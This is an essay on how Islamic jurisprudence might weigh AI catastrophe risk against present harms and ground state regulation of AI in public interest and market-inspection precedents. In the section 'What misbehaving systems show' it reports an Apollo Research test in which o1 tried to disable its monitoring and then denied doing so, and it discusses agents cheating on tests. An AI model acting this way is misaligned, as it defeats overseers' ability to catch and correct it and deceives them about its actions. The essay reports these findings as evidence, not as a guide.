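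Al-Sadr came closest to treating likelihood and gravity as separate quantities. In his legal theory, some rules for acting in ignorance depend on how likely something is, and others on how important it is. But he was explaining how God might rank His own commands when people cannot tell them apart, and did not propose a formula for weighing disasters.

But converting these legal categories into percentages loses important information. Legal certainty does not require a probability of 100%: a worshipper who washed at eight and has doubts at one o'clock still counts as clean, though he is no longer sure. A percentage also leaves out the starting presumption, which explains why Abu Hamid could forbid the doubtful sheep and allow the doubtful water. And it does not show where a suspicion came from, which decided the case of the dying man.

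It also leaves out whether the law accepts that kind of evidence. Iqra Online describes a modern Shi'i view on which the knowledge people need in religious matters is whatever has probative force, meaning that people can be excused for acting on it and convicted for ignoring it. Complete certainty has this force, but so do ordinary confidence and some kinds of probable knowledge. Two qualified witnesses may be enough for a judge even if he privately thinks their claim is less likely to be true than one made by a single witness he trusts completely. For the same reason, an expert's estimate that AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe would not settle much for a jurist, who would still have to ask what it rests on and whether the law lets anyone act on such evidence.

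## Speculative AI catastrophe against harms already occurring

No known fatwa rules on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, or on the danger of AI causing human extinction. The Muslims who have written about these subjects are mostly theologians, philosophers and computer scientists, and they rarely estimate how likely a catastrophe is. A jurist who wanted to grade the danger would have little precedent and would have to start with the technical evidence.

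### What Muslim scholars have said

In *The Future and the Artificial*, Chaudhary (2024) criticises AI as it already exists. He thinks its spread through society needs scrutiny even if the systems never improve as much as enthusiasts and alarmists expect. He compares AI engineers to Pharaoh's sorcerers, who made ropes and staffs look alive. He argues that engineers likewise make machines seem to have minds while hiding the data centres and human labour they depend on. He also compares AI models to the golden calf, which the people of Moses made by melting down their valuables. In his comparison, companies make the models from humanity's books and art, and some people come close to worshipping the result.

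Chaudhary wants people to keep "the option to say no" to AI, both individually and as communities, without suffering for it. That option is a good protection against an unwanted chatbot at work, but not against a catastrophe, which could kill people who had never used AI. Someone could extend his argument, though Chaudhary does not, to say that a community has no real option to refuse superintelligence unless it can stop others from building it.

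Shoaib Malik is more hopeful. Abdelnour's *Artificial Intelligence and the Islamic Theology of Technology* (2025) reports that Malik acknowledges AI's risks but treats them as intellectual provocations rather than existential dangers. He considers whether AI muftis, or new schools of law built around AI, might enrich Islamic scholarship. He also asks whether a machine could challenge the belief that nobody can produce anything like the Quran, and suggests that the attempt might confirm it.

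Chaudhary and Malik disagree mainly about how AI will affect faith and people's understanding of themselves. Malik's position, as Abdelnour describes it, does not show that an AI disaster is unlikely, so an engineer would be wrong to cite him as an authority for ignoring that danger.

Other authors discuss superintelligence explicitly, but they also treat it as a theological question. In *Answering Divine Love*, Yusuf Çelik accepts that it may exceed humans in intelligence and power, and asks what would still distinguish them. His answer is their capacity to respond to God's love, which assumes that humans survive. In *Mimicking man, reaching God?*, Tengku Sembok (2026) asks whether superintelligence is plausible in Islamic thought. The danger he names is *shirk*, the sin of attributing divine qualities to anything besides God.

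Harris and Azlan, in *The Question of Intelligence in the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, build on older arguments that nobody can create a thinking, conscious machine. A jurist who agreed would still have reason to fear a catastrophe, because an AI system that effectively pursued a badly chosen goal could cause one without being conscious, just as a virus could. AbuTaleb and colleagues also deny that AI has a will of its own, but they conclude that the people who build and deploy it must answer for the damage it causes.

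A few works address the subject more directly. Noordin and Zailan (2025) find that warnings about existential risk from Stephen Hawking, Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk fit Islamic teaching on accountability. Assahifa's opinion article *Is Artificial Intelligence Haram?* quotes Musk's remark that humanity might be a "biological bootloader for digital superintelligence" as evidence that AI's creators mean to do away with traditional human values. This argument is about motives, so a jurist would still need to know whether the technology can do what its creators supposedly want.

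Engels offers a partial explanation for the gap in *Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and Transhumanism in Islamic Thought*, a commentator's overview. He finds that Muslim scholars have deeper reservations about remaking human beings than about intelligent machines.

Muslim scholars also had a chance to take a position without writing a fatwa. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* reports almost 65,000 signatures within weeks. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*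 (Hardin, 2026) names only Christian religious figures: the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and the papal adviser Paolo Benanti. Given the number of signatories, some are very probably Muslim, but no Muslim jurist is known to have signed. A signature would not be a ruling anyway, because it gives no legal reasoning for other jurists to examine.

The signatories' demand reverses the presumption of permissibility. Most jurists' default would require critics to show that superintelligence is dangerous, but the statement requires developers to convince scientists first that it is safe. The demand for public support also raises the question of whose support is needed. Hardin cites a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted development to wait for scientific agreement on safety. The poll did not include people in Indonesia or Egypt, whom a catastrophe would also kill.

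### What the experts' numbers are worth

In 2023 many leading AI scientists signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Their signatures show that some experts in the field take this risk seriously. But the statement gives no probability, and people can agree that a risk deserves priority while disagreeing about how large it is.

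Experts who do give numbers disagree a great deal:

- Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".
- Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, said in December 2024 that the chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years was 10 to 20%.
- Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The median estimate for extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.
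- In a 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, gave 0.38%.

These people were not all predicting the same event over the same period, and the two group estimates are older than most recent progress in AI. But the gap between 0.38% and 25% is too wide to come only from differences in wording. The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks the fear is misplaced because he sees no reason a superintelligent machine would want to preserve itself.

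On the modern percentage scale for fiqh, every one of these estimates is a "fancy" because it is below 50%. A jurist who relied on the scale alone would not need to decide which expert was right, although an insurer would treat a 0.38% risk very differently from a 25% risk.

A jurist who looked instead at the evidence behind the estimates would have to decide which experts to consult. Fazal takes up a term from Mohammed Ghaly, who called medical scientists "co-muftis" because their account of the facts had begun to shape the rulings. The problem is worse for AI catastrophe because a doctor can show a mufti how an operation has gone for previous patients, while no comparable record exists for human extinction. If the ruling depended on whether the risk was 1% or 20%, the choice of expert would largely determine it.

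One could argue that developers' own risk estimates should count against them. Under article 79 of the Mejelle, a person is bound by his own admission, and a chief executive who gives his industry a one-in-four chance of a very bad outcome seems to be admitting that the risk is serious. The analogy is imperfect because an admission normally concerns a fact the speaker knows, such as a debt, while this is a forecast. Developers may also gain from sounding dangerous, because it makes their products seem powerful. Chaudhary accuses AI's promoters of exaggerating the nature of their systems, and a jurist who agreed with him might discount their fears as well as their promises.

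### What misbehaving systems show

There is better evidence about how AI systems behave in tests. In December 2024 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deception, published an evaluation of models including o1, which OpenAI has since replaced.

In one test, researchers told o1 to pursue a goal at all costs and let it discover that a monitoring system would get in the way. In about 5% of runs, o1 tried to switch the monitoring off. When they questioned it afterwards, it usually denied what it had done.

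Even much more frequent misconduct would not show that a catastrophe is likely. If an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, cheated in 60% of test runs, a jurist still could not take this as grounds for preponderant belief in a catastrophe. The figure would measure only how often the agent cheated on certain tasks. To cause a catastrophe, the system would also have to be able to do great damage, have the opportunity, get past any safeguards, and keep going after people noticed.

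Suppose that agents cheat in 10% of runs, that one cheat in a thousand gets around a safety control, and that one in a million of those leads to a disaster nobody can stop. The chance of disaster would be one in ten billion per run, or about one disaster a year if there were ten billion runs a year. If only one in a billion of the cheats that got around a control led to disaster, there would be about one disaster every thousand years. Testers can measure how often agents cheat, but how often a cheat that gets around a control leads to disaster is far more uncertain, because nobody has measured it.

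A low cheating rate is not very reassuring either. If the model that cheats least is also the most capable, one serious lapse might do more damage than many lapses by a weaker model. An engineer at a chemical plant who switched off an alarm once would be more worrying than a night watchman who stole biscuits every shift, because the watchman's employer could learn something about his character from the thefts but little about whether he would burn the building down.

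For this reason, o1's attempts to switch off its monitoring matter more than a high rate of petty cheating would. Developers rely on monitoring to catch a dangerous system before the damage becomes permanent, and the attempts are evidence that a model can try to disable this safeguard. They are weaker evidence that such behaviour will lead to catastrophe, since the researchers staged the situation and pushed the model to pursue its goal.

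Comparing models could also help a jurist judge whether a harm is avoidable. If one company could build a useful agent that hardly ever cheated, high rates of cheating would probably not be inevitable, and a developer whose system cheated half the time would struggle to argue that the benefit and the harm are inseparable. AbuTaleb and colleagues hold that developers can constrain AI by design, with safeguards, checks and human approval, so they blame harm mostly on companies that deploy immature systems. But a model that tries to switch off its own monitoring is a reason to doubt that such constraints always hold.

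### One per cent a year

Suppose developing frontier AI carries a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. In any one year catastrophe looks rare, and al-Shatibi's grades permit an act that rarely leads to harm. But if the annual risk stays the same, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 30 years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%.

The ruling then depends on which act the jurist judges. Suppose also that developers worldwide carry out 20 large training runs a year, that each run contributes equally to the risk, and that one company carries out a fifth of them.

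| What the jurist judges | Chance of catastrophe | Result under al-Shatibi's grades |
|---|---|---|
| One training run | About 0.05% | Rare, so permitted |
| All training runs in one year | 1% | Rare, so permitted |
| One company's runs over 30 years | About 6% | Probably rare, so permitted |
| A policy of allowing all runs for 30 years | About 26% | Arguably "often, but not usually", so disputed |

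An engineer who asked a mufti about next month's training run could therefore be told that it is permitted. If every other engineer got the same answer, their permitted acts could add up to a risk that many jurists would forbid. The same mufti might give a different answer to a ruler deciding on the whole policy.

The schools' dispute over credit sales is loosely analogous. Al-Shafi'i judged each sale and Malik judged the whole practice, which suggests that a Maliki would have more reason to judge the policy and a Shafi'i the single run. But al-Shafi'i was refusing to convict people on suspicion of hidden motives, and he might not have objected to adding up physical risks. The word "often" also described a wrong that had already occurred in many sales, while the 26% is the chance of an event that may never happen.

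Al-Shatibi's own example supports an objection to adding up risk over time. He permitted digging a well where people seldom pass. If enough people dig such wells, somebody will almost certainly fall into one, yet this does not make well-digging wrong. A developer could argue that training runs are like wells, and that anyone who adds up 30 years of risk must also add up 30 years of benefits.

This reply works well for most technologies, but it is weaker for catastrophic AI risk. If a man falls into a well and dies, the town keeps its other wells and can fence them. After a catastrophe that killed everyone, there would be no further benefits to weigh against the loss and nobody to improve the precautions.

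The maxim that the rare is like the non-existent makes the difficulty worse. If a jurist treats each year's 1% risk as zero, the risk over 30 years must also be zero, which is plainly false. The duty to avert a possible harm avoids this problem because it applies to a single training run as much as to the whole policy. That duty mainly supports investigation, so a mufti might let the engineer go ahead, but only after testing for the danger.

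The 26% figure also assumes that the yearly risk stays constant. If engineers halved it every ten years, from 1% to 0.5% and then 0.25%, the total over 30 years would be about 16%. If it doubled every ten years because systems became more powerful faster than they became safer, the total would be about 51%, and a jurist who started from the same 1% would now consider the catastrophe more likely than not. So it may be more useful to ask developers whether the risk is rising or falling than to argue about its exact size today.

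### The case for putting present harms first

All this arithmetic depends on a guessed number. The simplest reason to deal first with the harms AI has already done is that they don't require such a guess.

Soleh Hasan Wahid examined 39 incidents in which AI affected religion. Discrimination by algorithms and religious misinformation made up more than a third of them. Most incidents were accidents caused by bias or error after a system's release, though in some cases people deliberately used AI to discriminate or spread religious hatred. Facebook's moderation system, the Chinese government's surveillance AI and OpenAI's language model were involved most often. Wahid judges the damage to range from moderate to critical, and finds that most cases threatened essentials that Islamic law protects, such as religion and life, not just conveniences. Because he selected incidents that had affected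 religion, they cannot show how often AI causes harm in general, but they do give jurists many existing harms to rule on.

Present harms also have victims who can speak for themselves. A worshipper whose posts Facebook wrongly removed can explain what happened, and a judge can hear the company's side. Nobody can question the victims of a future catastrophe, so others must speak for them and may claim more than the evidence supports. Supporters of the Saudi ban on women driving also warned of terrible consequences, and the ban harmed families while the jurists waited for those consequences.

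The argument from justice to the poor may be stronger still. AbuTaleb and colleagues describe how technology companies outsource content moderation and AI training to workers in developing countries. These workers have to look at traumatic material, often without enough psychological support, while the companies keep the profits. If a government sent all its inspectors to look for signs of a future catastrophe, it would in effect make the workers with the least power to protect themselves wait for help.

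### The case for putting catastrophe first

Critics of this ordering can answer that certainty is only one thing jurists weigh. AbuTaleb and colleagues give four tests for which AI problems deserve priority: how many people a problem affects, how severe it is, how certain it is, and whether people have an alternative to using AI. A catastrophe would rank first on number and severity, while present harms rank first on certainty. AbuTaleb and colleagues don't say which test prevails when they conflict, but they call restraint a necessity where harm is "credible and far-reaching", and a harm can be credible without being certain.

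A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, far more than anyone could attribute to AI so far. But a jurist can't rely on expected deaths alone, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction amounts to eight, and anyone can invent a hundred such scenarios. Requiring evidence excludes them. The case for attending to AI catastrophe is therefore only as strong as the evidence that the danger is real, such as o1's attempts to switch off its monitoring.

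Irreversibility is another reason to prioritize catastrophic risks, though people sometimes overstate it, since many present harms are irreversible too. AbuTaleb and colleagues mention reports that armies have used AI to identify human targets in Gaza and Ukraine, and nobody can compensate a person killed because a machine wrongly identified them as a target. But the survivors of a mistaken strike can still punish those responsible and change the rules, which would be impossible after extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI.

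The experience of social media supports acting early. AbuTaleb and colleagues argue that Muslim scholars responded to it only after people had formed habits and companies had built businesses around those habits, which made the harms much harder to undo. Scholars who waited for certainty about social media would have got it too late to use it well, and certainty about a catastrophe would come only when it happened.

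### Dividing the work

These arguments mostly apply to different decisions, so they conflict less than they seem to. Certainty and identifiable victims matter most when a court awards compensation or punishes somebody, which it can do only for harms already occurring. Irreversibility matters most before a developer trains or releases a system, when prevention is still possible. A review before launch could address both kinds of harm, since the same inspectors could check a model for religious bias and for attempts to disable its monitoring.

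Preventing catastrophe and addressing present harms still compete for people and money. Suppose a ministry has 20 inspectors, enough to investigate complaints about discriminatory software or to examine frontier laboratories thoroughly, but not both. Jurists already have a category that would help, the communal obligation, which somebody must fulfil but not everybody. If guarding against catastrophe were such an obligation, most of the inspectors could work on present harms, provided that enough of their colleagues, at home or abroad, were competently monitoring the laboratories. If nobody was monitoring them, the whole community would be at fault, however well its inspectors dealt with present harms.

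## Public interest and the state's power to regulate AI

A ministry needs legal authority to inspect an AI laboratory, and no Quranic verse or hadith mentions AI. Jurists can look for that authority in two doctrines. The first, unrestricted public interest (*maslaha mursala*), lets a jurist base a ruling on a benefit that revelation neither specifically endorses nor rejects. The second, governance according to the sharia (*siyasa shar'iyya*), lets a ruler make policy for the public good within the limits of Islamic law.

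### Interests with no text for or against them

As Makdisi explains in *Hard Cases and Human Judgment In Islamic and Common Law*, al-Ghazali counted something as a public interest only if it preserved one of the five essentials, not merely because people wanted it. He set this limit because he took the five essentials to be the purposes of the law.

Sometimes a text already supports the interest. The Quran's punishment for theft, for example, protects property. Other times a text rules the interest out. Suppose a ruler breaks the Ramadan fast and owes the prescribed penalty of freeing a slave. Two months of fasting might deter him better, since he can easily afford slaves, but al-Ghazali held that nobody may substitute it. He warned that jurists who changed one fixed rule to suit the circumstances could change them all, and that rulers would then stop trusting their opinions.

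An interest is unrestricted when no specific text settles the matter either way. Mtupah (1990), in *The Theory of Al-Masalih Al-Mursalah in Islamic Law*, gives the example of the hostels that the caliph Umar ibn Abd al-Aziz set up for travellers in the eighth century. A modern example is the registration of marriages, which makes it harder to lie about them in court. Kayadibi (2007), in *Al-Ṭūfī-Centred Approach to Al-Maṣlaḥah Al-Mursalah (Public Interest) in Islamic Law*, uses this example to show that the benefit must be genuine, not imaginary. The benefit must also serve people in general and not contradict a text or a consensus.

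Jurists disagreed about where such an interest gets its authority. Makdisi explains that al-Ghazali wanted support from many texts taken together, even if no single text covered the case. Ibn Taymiyya let reason identify the benefit, as long as no text contradicted it. A rule to stop AI systems from killing people would meet both standards, since many texts protect life. A rule to help a country's AI companies compete abroad would be easier to defend on Ibn Taymiyya's view.

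### Malik's acceptance and al-Shafi'i's reserve

Malik relied on public interest more than the founder of any other Sunni school. According to Mtupah, he let a judge imprison a suspect before anyone had proved the charge, so that justice could be done. Later Malikis applied the doctrine to war. When an enemy threatened a Muslim land that could not afford to equip its soldiers, a group of Andalusian jurists let the ruler tax the rich beyond the alms that Islamic law requires.

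Al-Shafi'i was more reserved, and accused jurists who ruled by their own preference (*istihsan*) of making up law. His followers disagreed about how far this objection went. Al-Juwayni said that al-Shafi'i accepted public interests that resembled ones the law already recognises. Al-Zanjani, a thirteenth-century jurist of the same school, said that al-Shafi'i accepted any interest based on the law's general principles.

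Mtupah concludes that all four founders accepted the doctrine under different names. This is probably too generous to al-Shafi'i, because the evidence is mostly rulings that later writers explained by public interest. For example, if witnesses cause a judge to dissolve a marriage and then withdraw their testimony, al-Shafi'i makes them pay the value of the woman's dower. He may have reached that ruling by analogy with other kinds of damage. Al-Qarafi made a better argument for a wide consensus when he observed that jurists who rejected public interest in theory still relied on it to explain their rulings.

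### Al-Tufi's argument from the no-harm hadith

Najm al-Din al-Tufi, a Hanbali who died in 1316, went much further than Malik. In a commentary on the no-harm hadith, he argued that public interest could prevail even over a text or a consensus. Kayadibi translates the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The Prophet ruled out harm, and harm and benefit are opposites, so the law must secure people's benefit.
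2. Where a text or consensus agrees with public interest, there is nothing to dispute.
3. Where they conflict, a jurist should reconcile them if possible.
4. If that is impossible, public interest comes first, because it is the law's purpose and the other proofs are means to it.

Al-Tufi denied that this abolished any text. He said the hadith limited the text's scope, as one text often limits another. He also excluded worship and rules that fix an amount or penalty. Only God knows why the noon prayer has four units, but people know from reason and experience what benefits them in trade.

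He anticipated the objection that God knows people's interests better than they do, and agreed, but replied that God had given people ordinary ways of recognising their own benefit and that the no-harm hadith required them to use these. He answered the charge that no earlier Muslim had taught his method by arguing that truth depends on evidence, not on how many people accept it.

Another of his arguments is much weaker. He claimed that texts lead jurists to disagree, whereas public interest is real and everyone can agree on it. The modern jurist Abu Zahra replied that people's ideas of public interest vary enormously, and that a definite text at least gives them a fixed standard. The debate over AI supports Abu Zahra, since developers appeal to the good of humanity to argue for speeding up and their critics appeal to it to argue for slowing down.

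Other critics rejected the premise that public interest and the texts can conflict. The Syrian scholar al-Buti argued that a real public interest could never contradict a definite text. The late Ottoman scholar al-Kawthari called al-Tufi the first to open this door to evil and accused his followers of using public interest to permit whatever they wanted.

Mtupah's objection is more technical and more damaging. Jurists normally let a specific text limit a general one. The no-harm hadith is about as general as a text can be, so specific texts should limit it, and al-Tufi had this backwards. Even if the hadith did prevail, one text would be prevailing over another, rather than public interest prevailing over revelation.

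Scholars largely ignored al-Tufi's essay until the Syrian reformer Jamal al-Din al-Qasimi published it in 1906, and it has since become popular with people who want to modernise Islamic law. A government that wants to regulate AI has little need of the essay, because no scriptural text gives companies a right to release dangerous software, so a rule against releasing it would not have to override any text.

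### The captives in front of the enemy

Al-Ghazali's best-known case of public interest concerns an enemy army that advances behind Muslim captives. The Muslim soldiers cannot shoot without killing innocent captives. If they do not shoot, the enemy will defeat them and slaughter the whole Muslim community, and al-Ghazali adds that the captives will then die anyway.

No text deals with this situation. Al-Ghazali allowed the soldiers to shoot, reasoning that the law aims to minimize killing when it cannot prevent it. But he required the interest to be necessary, certain and universal, and the cases he compared it with show how strict these conditions are.

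| Case | May they kill? | Al-Ghazali's reason |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy advances behind captives and will destroy all the Muslims | Yes | The interest is necessary, certain and universal |
| An enemy inside a fortress uses a Muslim as a shield | No | The army does not need to take the fortress, and victory is uncertain |
| A boat will sink unless the passengers throw someone overboard | No | Only the people on the boat are in danger |
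| A starving group could survive by eating one member | No | Only that group is in danger |

He faced the objection that the Quran forbids killing a believer (4:93) and killing anyone without just cause (6:151). He replied that these verses still stand but shooting is an exception to them, because the law's purposes as a whole put the survival of the community before the life of one Muslim.

This argument does not depend on how many people are saved. Al-Ghazali held that jurists agree that the many do not take precedence over the few, which is why passengers on a boat may not drown one person to save twenty. The Malikis also allowed the army to shoot, but Mtupah explains their ruling as the lesser of two evils, with a few dying so that many may live. That reasoning would be much easier to extend to drowning one passenger to save the rest.

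### Would a ban on dangerous AI meet his conditions?

A government might want to ban the training of AI systems more capable than today's because it fears that people will lose control of them. No jurist is known to have applied al-Ghazali's conditions to such a ban.

A ban on a dangerous AI system could meet al-Ghazali's condition of necessity, since it would protect life. But in his example of an enemy fortress whose defenders use Muslim captives as shields, attacking is not a necessity, because the army can leave the fortress alone. Likewise, a government would not need a ban if testing or limits on access would remove the danger.

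Human extinction or a permanent loss of control would clearly be universal, even more so than the destruction of the Muslim community. A disaster that killed a million people in one country might not be, because al-Ghazali did not consider a group's death universal merely because the group was large. He had good reason to make his rule narrow, because it was about when to kill innocent people, even though it would be strange to call a million deaths a private matter.

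The condition of certainty is hard to meet for AI. In al-Ghazali's case the soldiers can see the enemy coming, though he also accepted a belief close to certainty when the danger threatened everyone. A few researchers, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 90%, but many other experts give far lower figures. With so much disagreement, a government could hardly treat the danger as nearly certain. It would also have to be sure that a ban would work. If laboratories in other countries carried on, the catastrophe might happen anyway, and the ban would resemble the attack on the fortress, where victory was uncertain.

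A rule that required certainty could also forbid the ban until it was too late to help. The soldiers become certain while they can still shoot, but certainty about AI might come only after a ban had stopped being useful.

### Why restricting a trade needs less

Al-Ghazali set these conditions for killing innocent people. A ban on a product would mainly take money and freedom from the people who wanted to build or use it. It might also lead to deaths, for instance by delaying a new medicine, but it would not be a decision to kill anyone.

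Al-Ghazali requires less certainty about the harm when only money is at stake. In *al-Mustasfa*, the same book in which he discusses the captives, he lets a ruler tax the rich to pay the army if the treasury is empty and people fear that the enemy will invade once the soldiers leave to earn a living. He forbids the tax while the soldiers still have plenty of money, so the ruler has to use the less burdensome remedy first.

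The tax is a much better precedent for AI regulation than the captives are. With both the tax and AI regulation, the state places a burden on people who have done nothing wrong in order to prevent a disaster that may never come. The comparison is imperfect because rulers had seen many invasions and knew what happened to undefended towns, while nobody has seen an AI catastrophe. A government would therefore have to show that its fear rested on evidence, such as tests in which a model tried to escape its controls.

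The amount of evidence the state needed would depend on the measure it proposed. A modest suspicion of harm might justify requiring companies to test their models, since this would cost little, but a permanent ban on a whole field of research would need far more evidence.

### What a ruler may restrict

Public interest may justify a rule, but only someone in authority can enforce it. Article 58 of the Mejelle makes the ruler's authority over his subjects depend on their welfare. A ruler who closed an AI company to please one of its competitors would exceed his authority, even if he followed every procedure.

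Within that limit, a ruler may restrict what is otherwise permitted. The Quran allows Muslim men to marry Jewish women, but the caliph Umar told Hudhayfa, one of the Companions, to divorce his Jewish wife. When Hudhayfa asked whether the marriage was forbidden, Umar said that it was not, but that he feared what would follow if others did the same.

This distinction would be useful for AI. If a mufti declares a technology forbidden, believers may think they would sin by using it anywhere, and a later mufti must explain why the ruling was wrong. If a government restricts it instead, the technology remains permissible in principle, and a later government can lift the restriction when the danger has passed. However, a ruler cannot use this power to permit what God forbids or to cancel a religious duty.

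Modern states claim a broader power than Umar used. *Recasting al-Siyāsa al-Sharʿiyya in 1920s Egypt* compares the medieval doctrine of Ibn Taymiyya and Ibn al-Qayyim with the version Egyptian writers developed in the 1920s. It uses a 1926 bill to show how the newer version gave the state its own authority to legislate on sharia matters, with a wider idea of public benefit. An AI regulator would probably depend on this newer version, since officials and engineers would write most of its rules. But jurists would then have less power to stop a government that called its own convenience the public benefit.

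### From market inspection to AI regulation

The market inspector (*muhtasib*) in medieval Muslim cities checked weights, food and workmanship, and could act before anyone was hurt. Al-Mawardi, a Shafi'i jurist who died in 1058, wrote that the inspector should stop shipowners from overloading their vessels or sailing in a strong wind. Most ships that sail in a strong wind presumably arrive, so the inspector could stop a ship without believing that it would sink.

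No known fatwa cites market inspection to support rules for frontier AI, but a jurist could use it to argue for several kinds of rule.

Licensing has the clearest precedent. In a twelfth-century manual for inspectors, al-Shayzari instructs them to examine eye doctors on a standard textbook by the physician Hunayn ibn Ishaq, and to let only those who know it treat patients. The doctor has to prove his competence even if nobody has shown that he is dangerous. A state could likewise require a company to show that it can secure and control a powerful model before training one. But engineers have not yet agreed on an equivalent of Hunayn's textbook for AI.

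Testing an AI model before release resembles inspecting a ship before it leaves port. A ship's inspector could see how low the vessel lay in the water, whereas a model may behave well in a test and badly afterwards. This is a reason to test the model after release as well as before.

The case for incident reporting draws on a story about the Prophet, who put his hand into a heap of grain in the market and found it damp underneath. He told the seller to put the wet grain on top, where people could see it. The seller's duty was to his customers, so the story does not directly support reporting to the state. Marriage registration helps to justify that kind of reporting, because if the state may keep records to stop people from lying about their marriages, it may also keep records to stop companies from hiding their systems' failures.

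The best precedent for a temporary ban comes from a year when poor people came to Medina in need of food, and the Prophet forbade Muslims to store the meat of their sacrifices for more than three days. He later told them that he had done so because of the visitors, and that they could store it again. Some jurists think the later permission ended the ban for good, while others think a ruler could restore it if the same need arose. On the second view, a government could suspend the training of more powerful models while engineers learned to control them, provided it said what would end the suspension. However, a long halt to AI research would be a greater burden than a limit on storing meat, and would require a stronger reason.

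### What official bodies have done

ICESCO and SDAIA launched an AI charter in Riyadh in September 2024. ICESCO is an organisation of Muslim-majority and other member countries that works on education, science and culture, and SDAIA is the Saudi government's data and AI authority. According to the abstract of their *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026), 53 ICESCO member countries approved the charter in March 2025, and the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's council highlighted it as a moral and strategic compass for AI at the session that produced Resolution 258.

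The abstract presents the charter as an answer to international charters that do not fully reflect Islamic values. The abstract does not mention unrestricted public interest or governance according to the sharia. Approval by 53 countries gives the charter considerable political weight, but companies do not have to obey it unless a state makes it law.

An appeal to Islamic values is not a legal argument, because a government can say that almost any AI policy serves justice and human dignity. To ground a rule in public interest, an official body would have to name the interest, check that no scriptural text settles the matter, show that the benefit is genuine and general, and explain why a smaller restriction would not be enough. AI rules from Saudi Arabia, Malaysia, Iran, Pakistan or Indonesia should be judged by this standard, even if their preambles mention Islam often.

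Scholars have named the doctrines more readily than this abstract does. Abdelnour, a theologian at Oxford and al-Azhar, argues that unrestricted public interest justifies using AI to improve health care, education and the environment. He uses a separate doctrine, blocking the means, to restrict harms such as privacy violations, biased algorithms and social manipulation. He therefore treats public interest mainly as a reason to build AI. This is legitimate, but al-Ghazali's tax shows that public interest can also justify restrictions.

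Abdelnour considers state regulation necessary but not sufficient. He cites the verse in which God says He does not change a people's condition until they change what is in themselves (13:11), and wants reform to begin with each user's intentions. This is good advice for someone who lets a chatbot do all their thinking, but it offers little protection against a dangerous model, because one careless laboratory could harm many conscientious users.

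### Surveillance and censorship

A ruler who can restrict anything for the public good can also restrict his critics. Resolution 258 sets a condition that AI must not insult beliefs, which could give a government a pretext to ban a chatbot that discusses religion too freely. Its condition about national security could be used to ban a chatbot that discusses the government. Makdisi quotes an English court that faced a similar problem in 1884, when two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten a boy pleaded necessity. The judges objected that such a plea lets the person who benefits from it decide whether the necessity exists.

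Classical doctrine gives individuals some protection when a state invokes the public interest against them. Malik is said to have approved of beating a suspected thief to make him confess. Al-Ghazali disagreed, because there is also a public interest in protecting suspects who may be innocent, and torturing an innocent person is worse than leaving a thief undeterred. By the same reasoning, a government could not jail people just because an AI system had given them a high risk score, though a government that preferred Malik's rule on imprisoning suspects might try to do so.

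Al-Mawardi forbade the market inspector to spy on people in search of hidden wrongs. He made an exception when a trustworthy person reported that a man had taken someone aside to kill him, since nobody could undo that harm. Applied to AI, the rule would count against monitoring millions of private conversations with chatbots in the hope of finding a criminal. The exception would allow inspectors to search a laboratory if a reliable employee reported that the company was hiding a dangerous model.

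These limits are sensible, but jurists cannot enforce them alone. A ruler who appoints muftis and judges can usually find one who agrees with him. Published reasons and a fixed end date for each restriction, along with courts that can overrule the government, would probably do more to prevent abuse than a stricter definition of public interest.

### Developers in other countries

A ruler's authority covers only his own territory, and most of the leading AI laboratories are in the United States and China. A Muslim-majority state could still refuse to let a foreign company sell a model in its market until the model passed a safety test, just as an inspector could turn away bad food regardless of who had grown it. But the company might prefer to give up a small market, and barring the model would not protect the state from a catastrophe that began elsewhere.

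States acting together would have more influence. If the 53 countries that approved the Riyadh Charter demanded the same tests, a company that refused would lose access to all of their markets. To regulate anything beyond access to those markets, they would need a treaty with the countries where the laboratories are. Islamic law treats treaties as binding, so a jurist could hold a Muslim ruler to one even when breaking it would help his own country's developers.

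A government might also consider attacking a foreign data centre. People work in these buildings, so al-Ghazali's conditions would apply in full, and uncertainty about the danger would rule out the attack. Makdisi compares this to an incident in 1837, when British forces destroyed the ship *Caroline* in American territory to stop supplies from reaching rebels in Canada, and killed two people. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, demanded proof of a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". A forecast that AI may cause a catastrophe within thirty years would not meet that standard.

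## How blocking the means differs from the precautionary principle

Attacking a foreign data centre would require near-certainty, but governments regulate many products on much weaker evidence. One common justification is the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against a serious threat. This principle overlaps with blocking the means, and some Muslim authors equate the two, but they lead to different conclusions when nobody can show whether a technology is safe.

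### The weak and strong versions

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, traces the precautionary principle to German environmental policy in the 1970s and reports versions of it in at least 14 international documents. Its supporters often cite asbestos. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that regulators used to disregard unproven dangers, and that by the time scientists established links such as that between asbestos and lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

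The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage to the environment, states may not put off cost-effective prevention just because the science is still uncertain. States may still decline to act for other reasons, such as expense.

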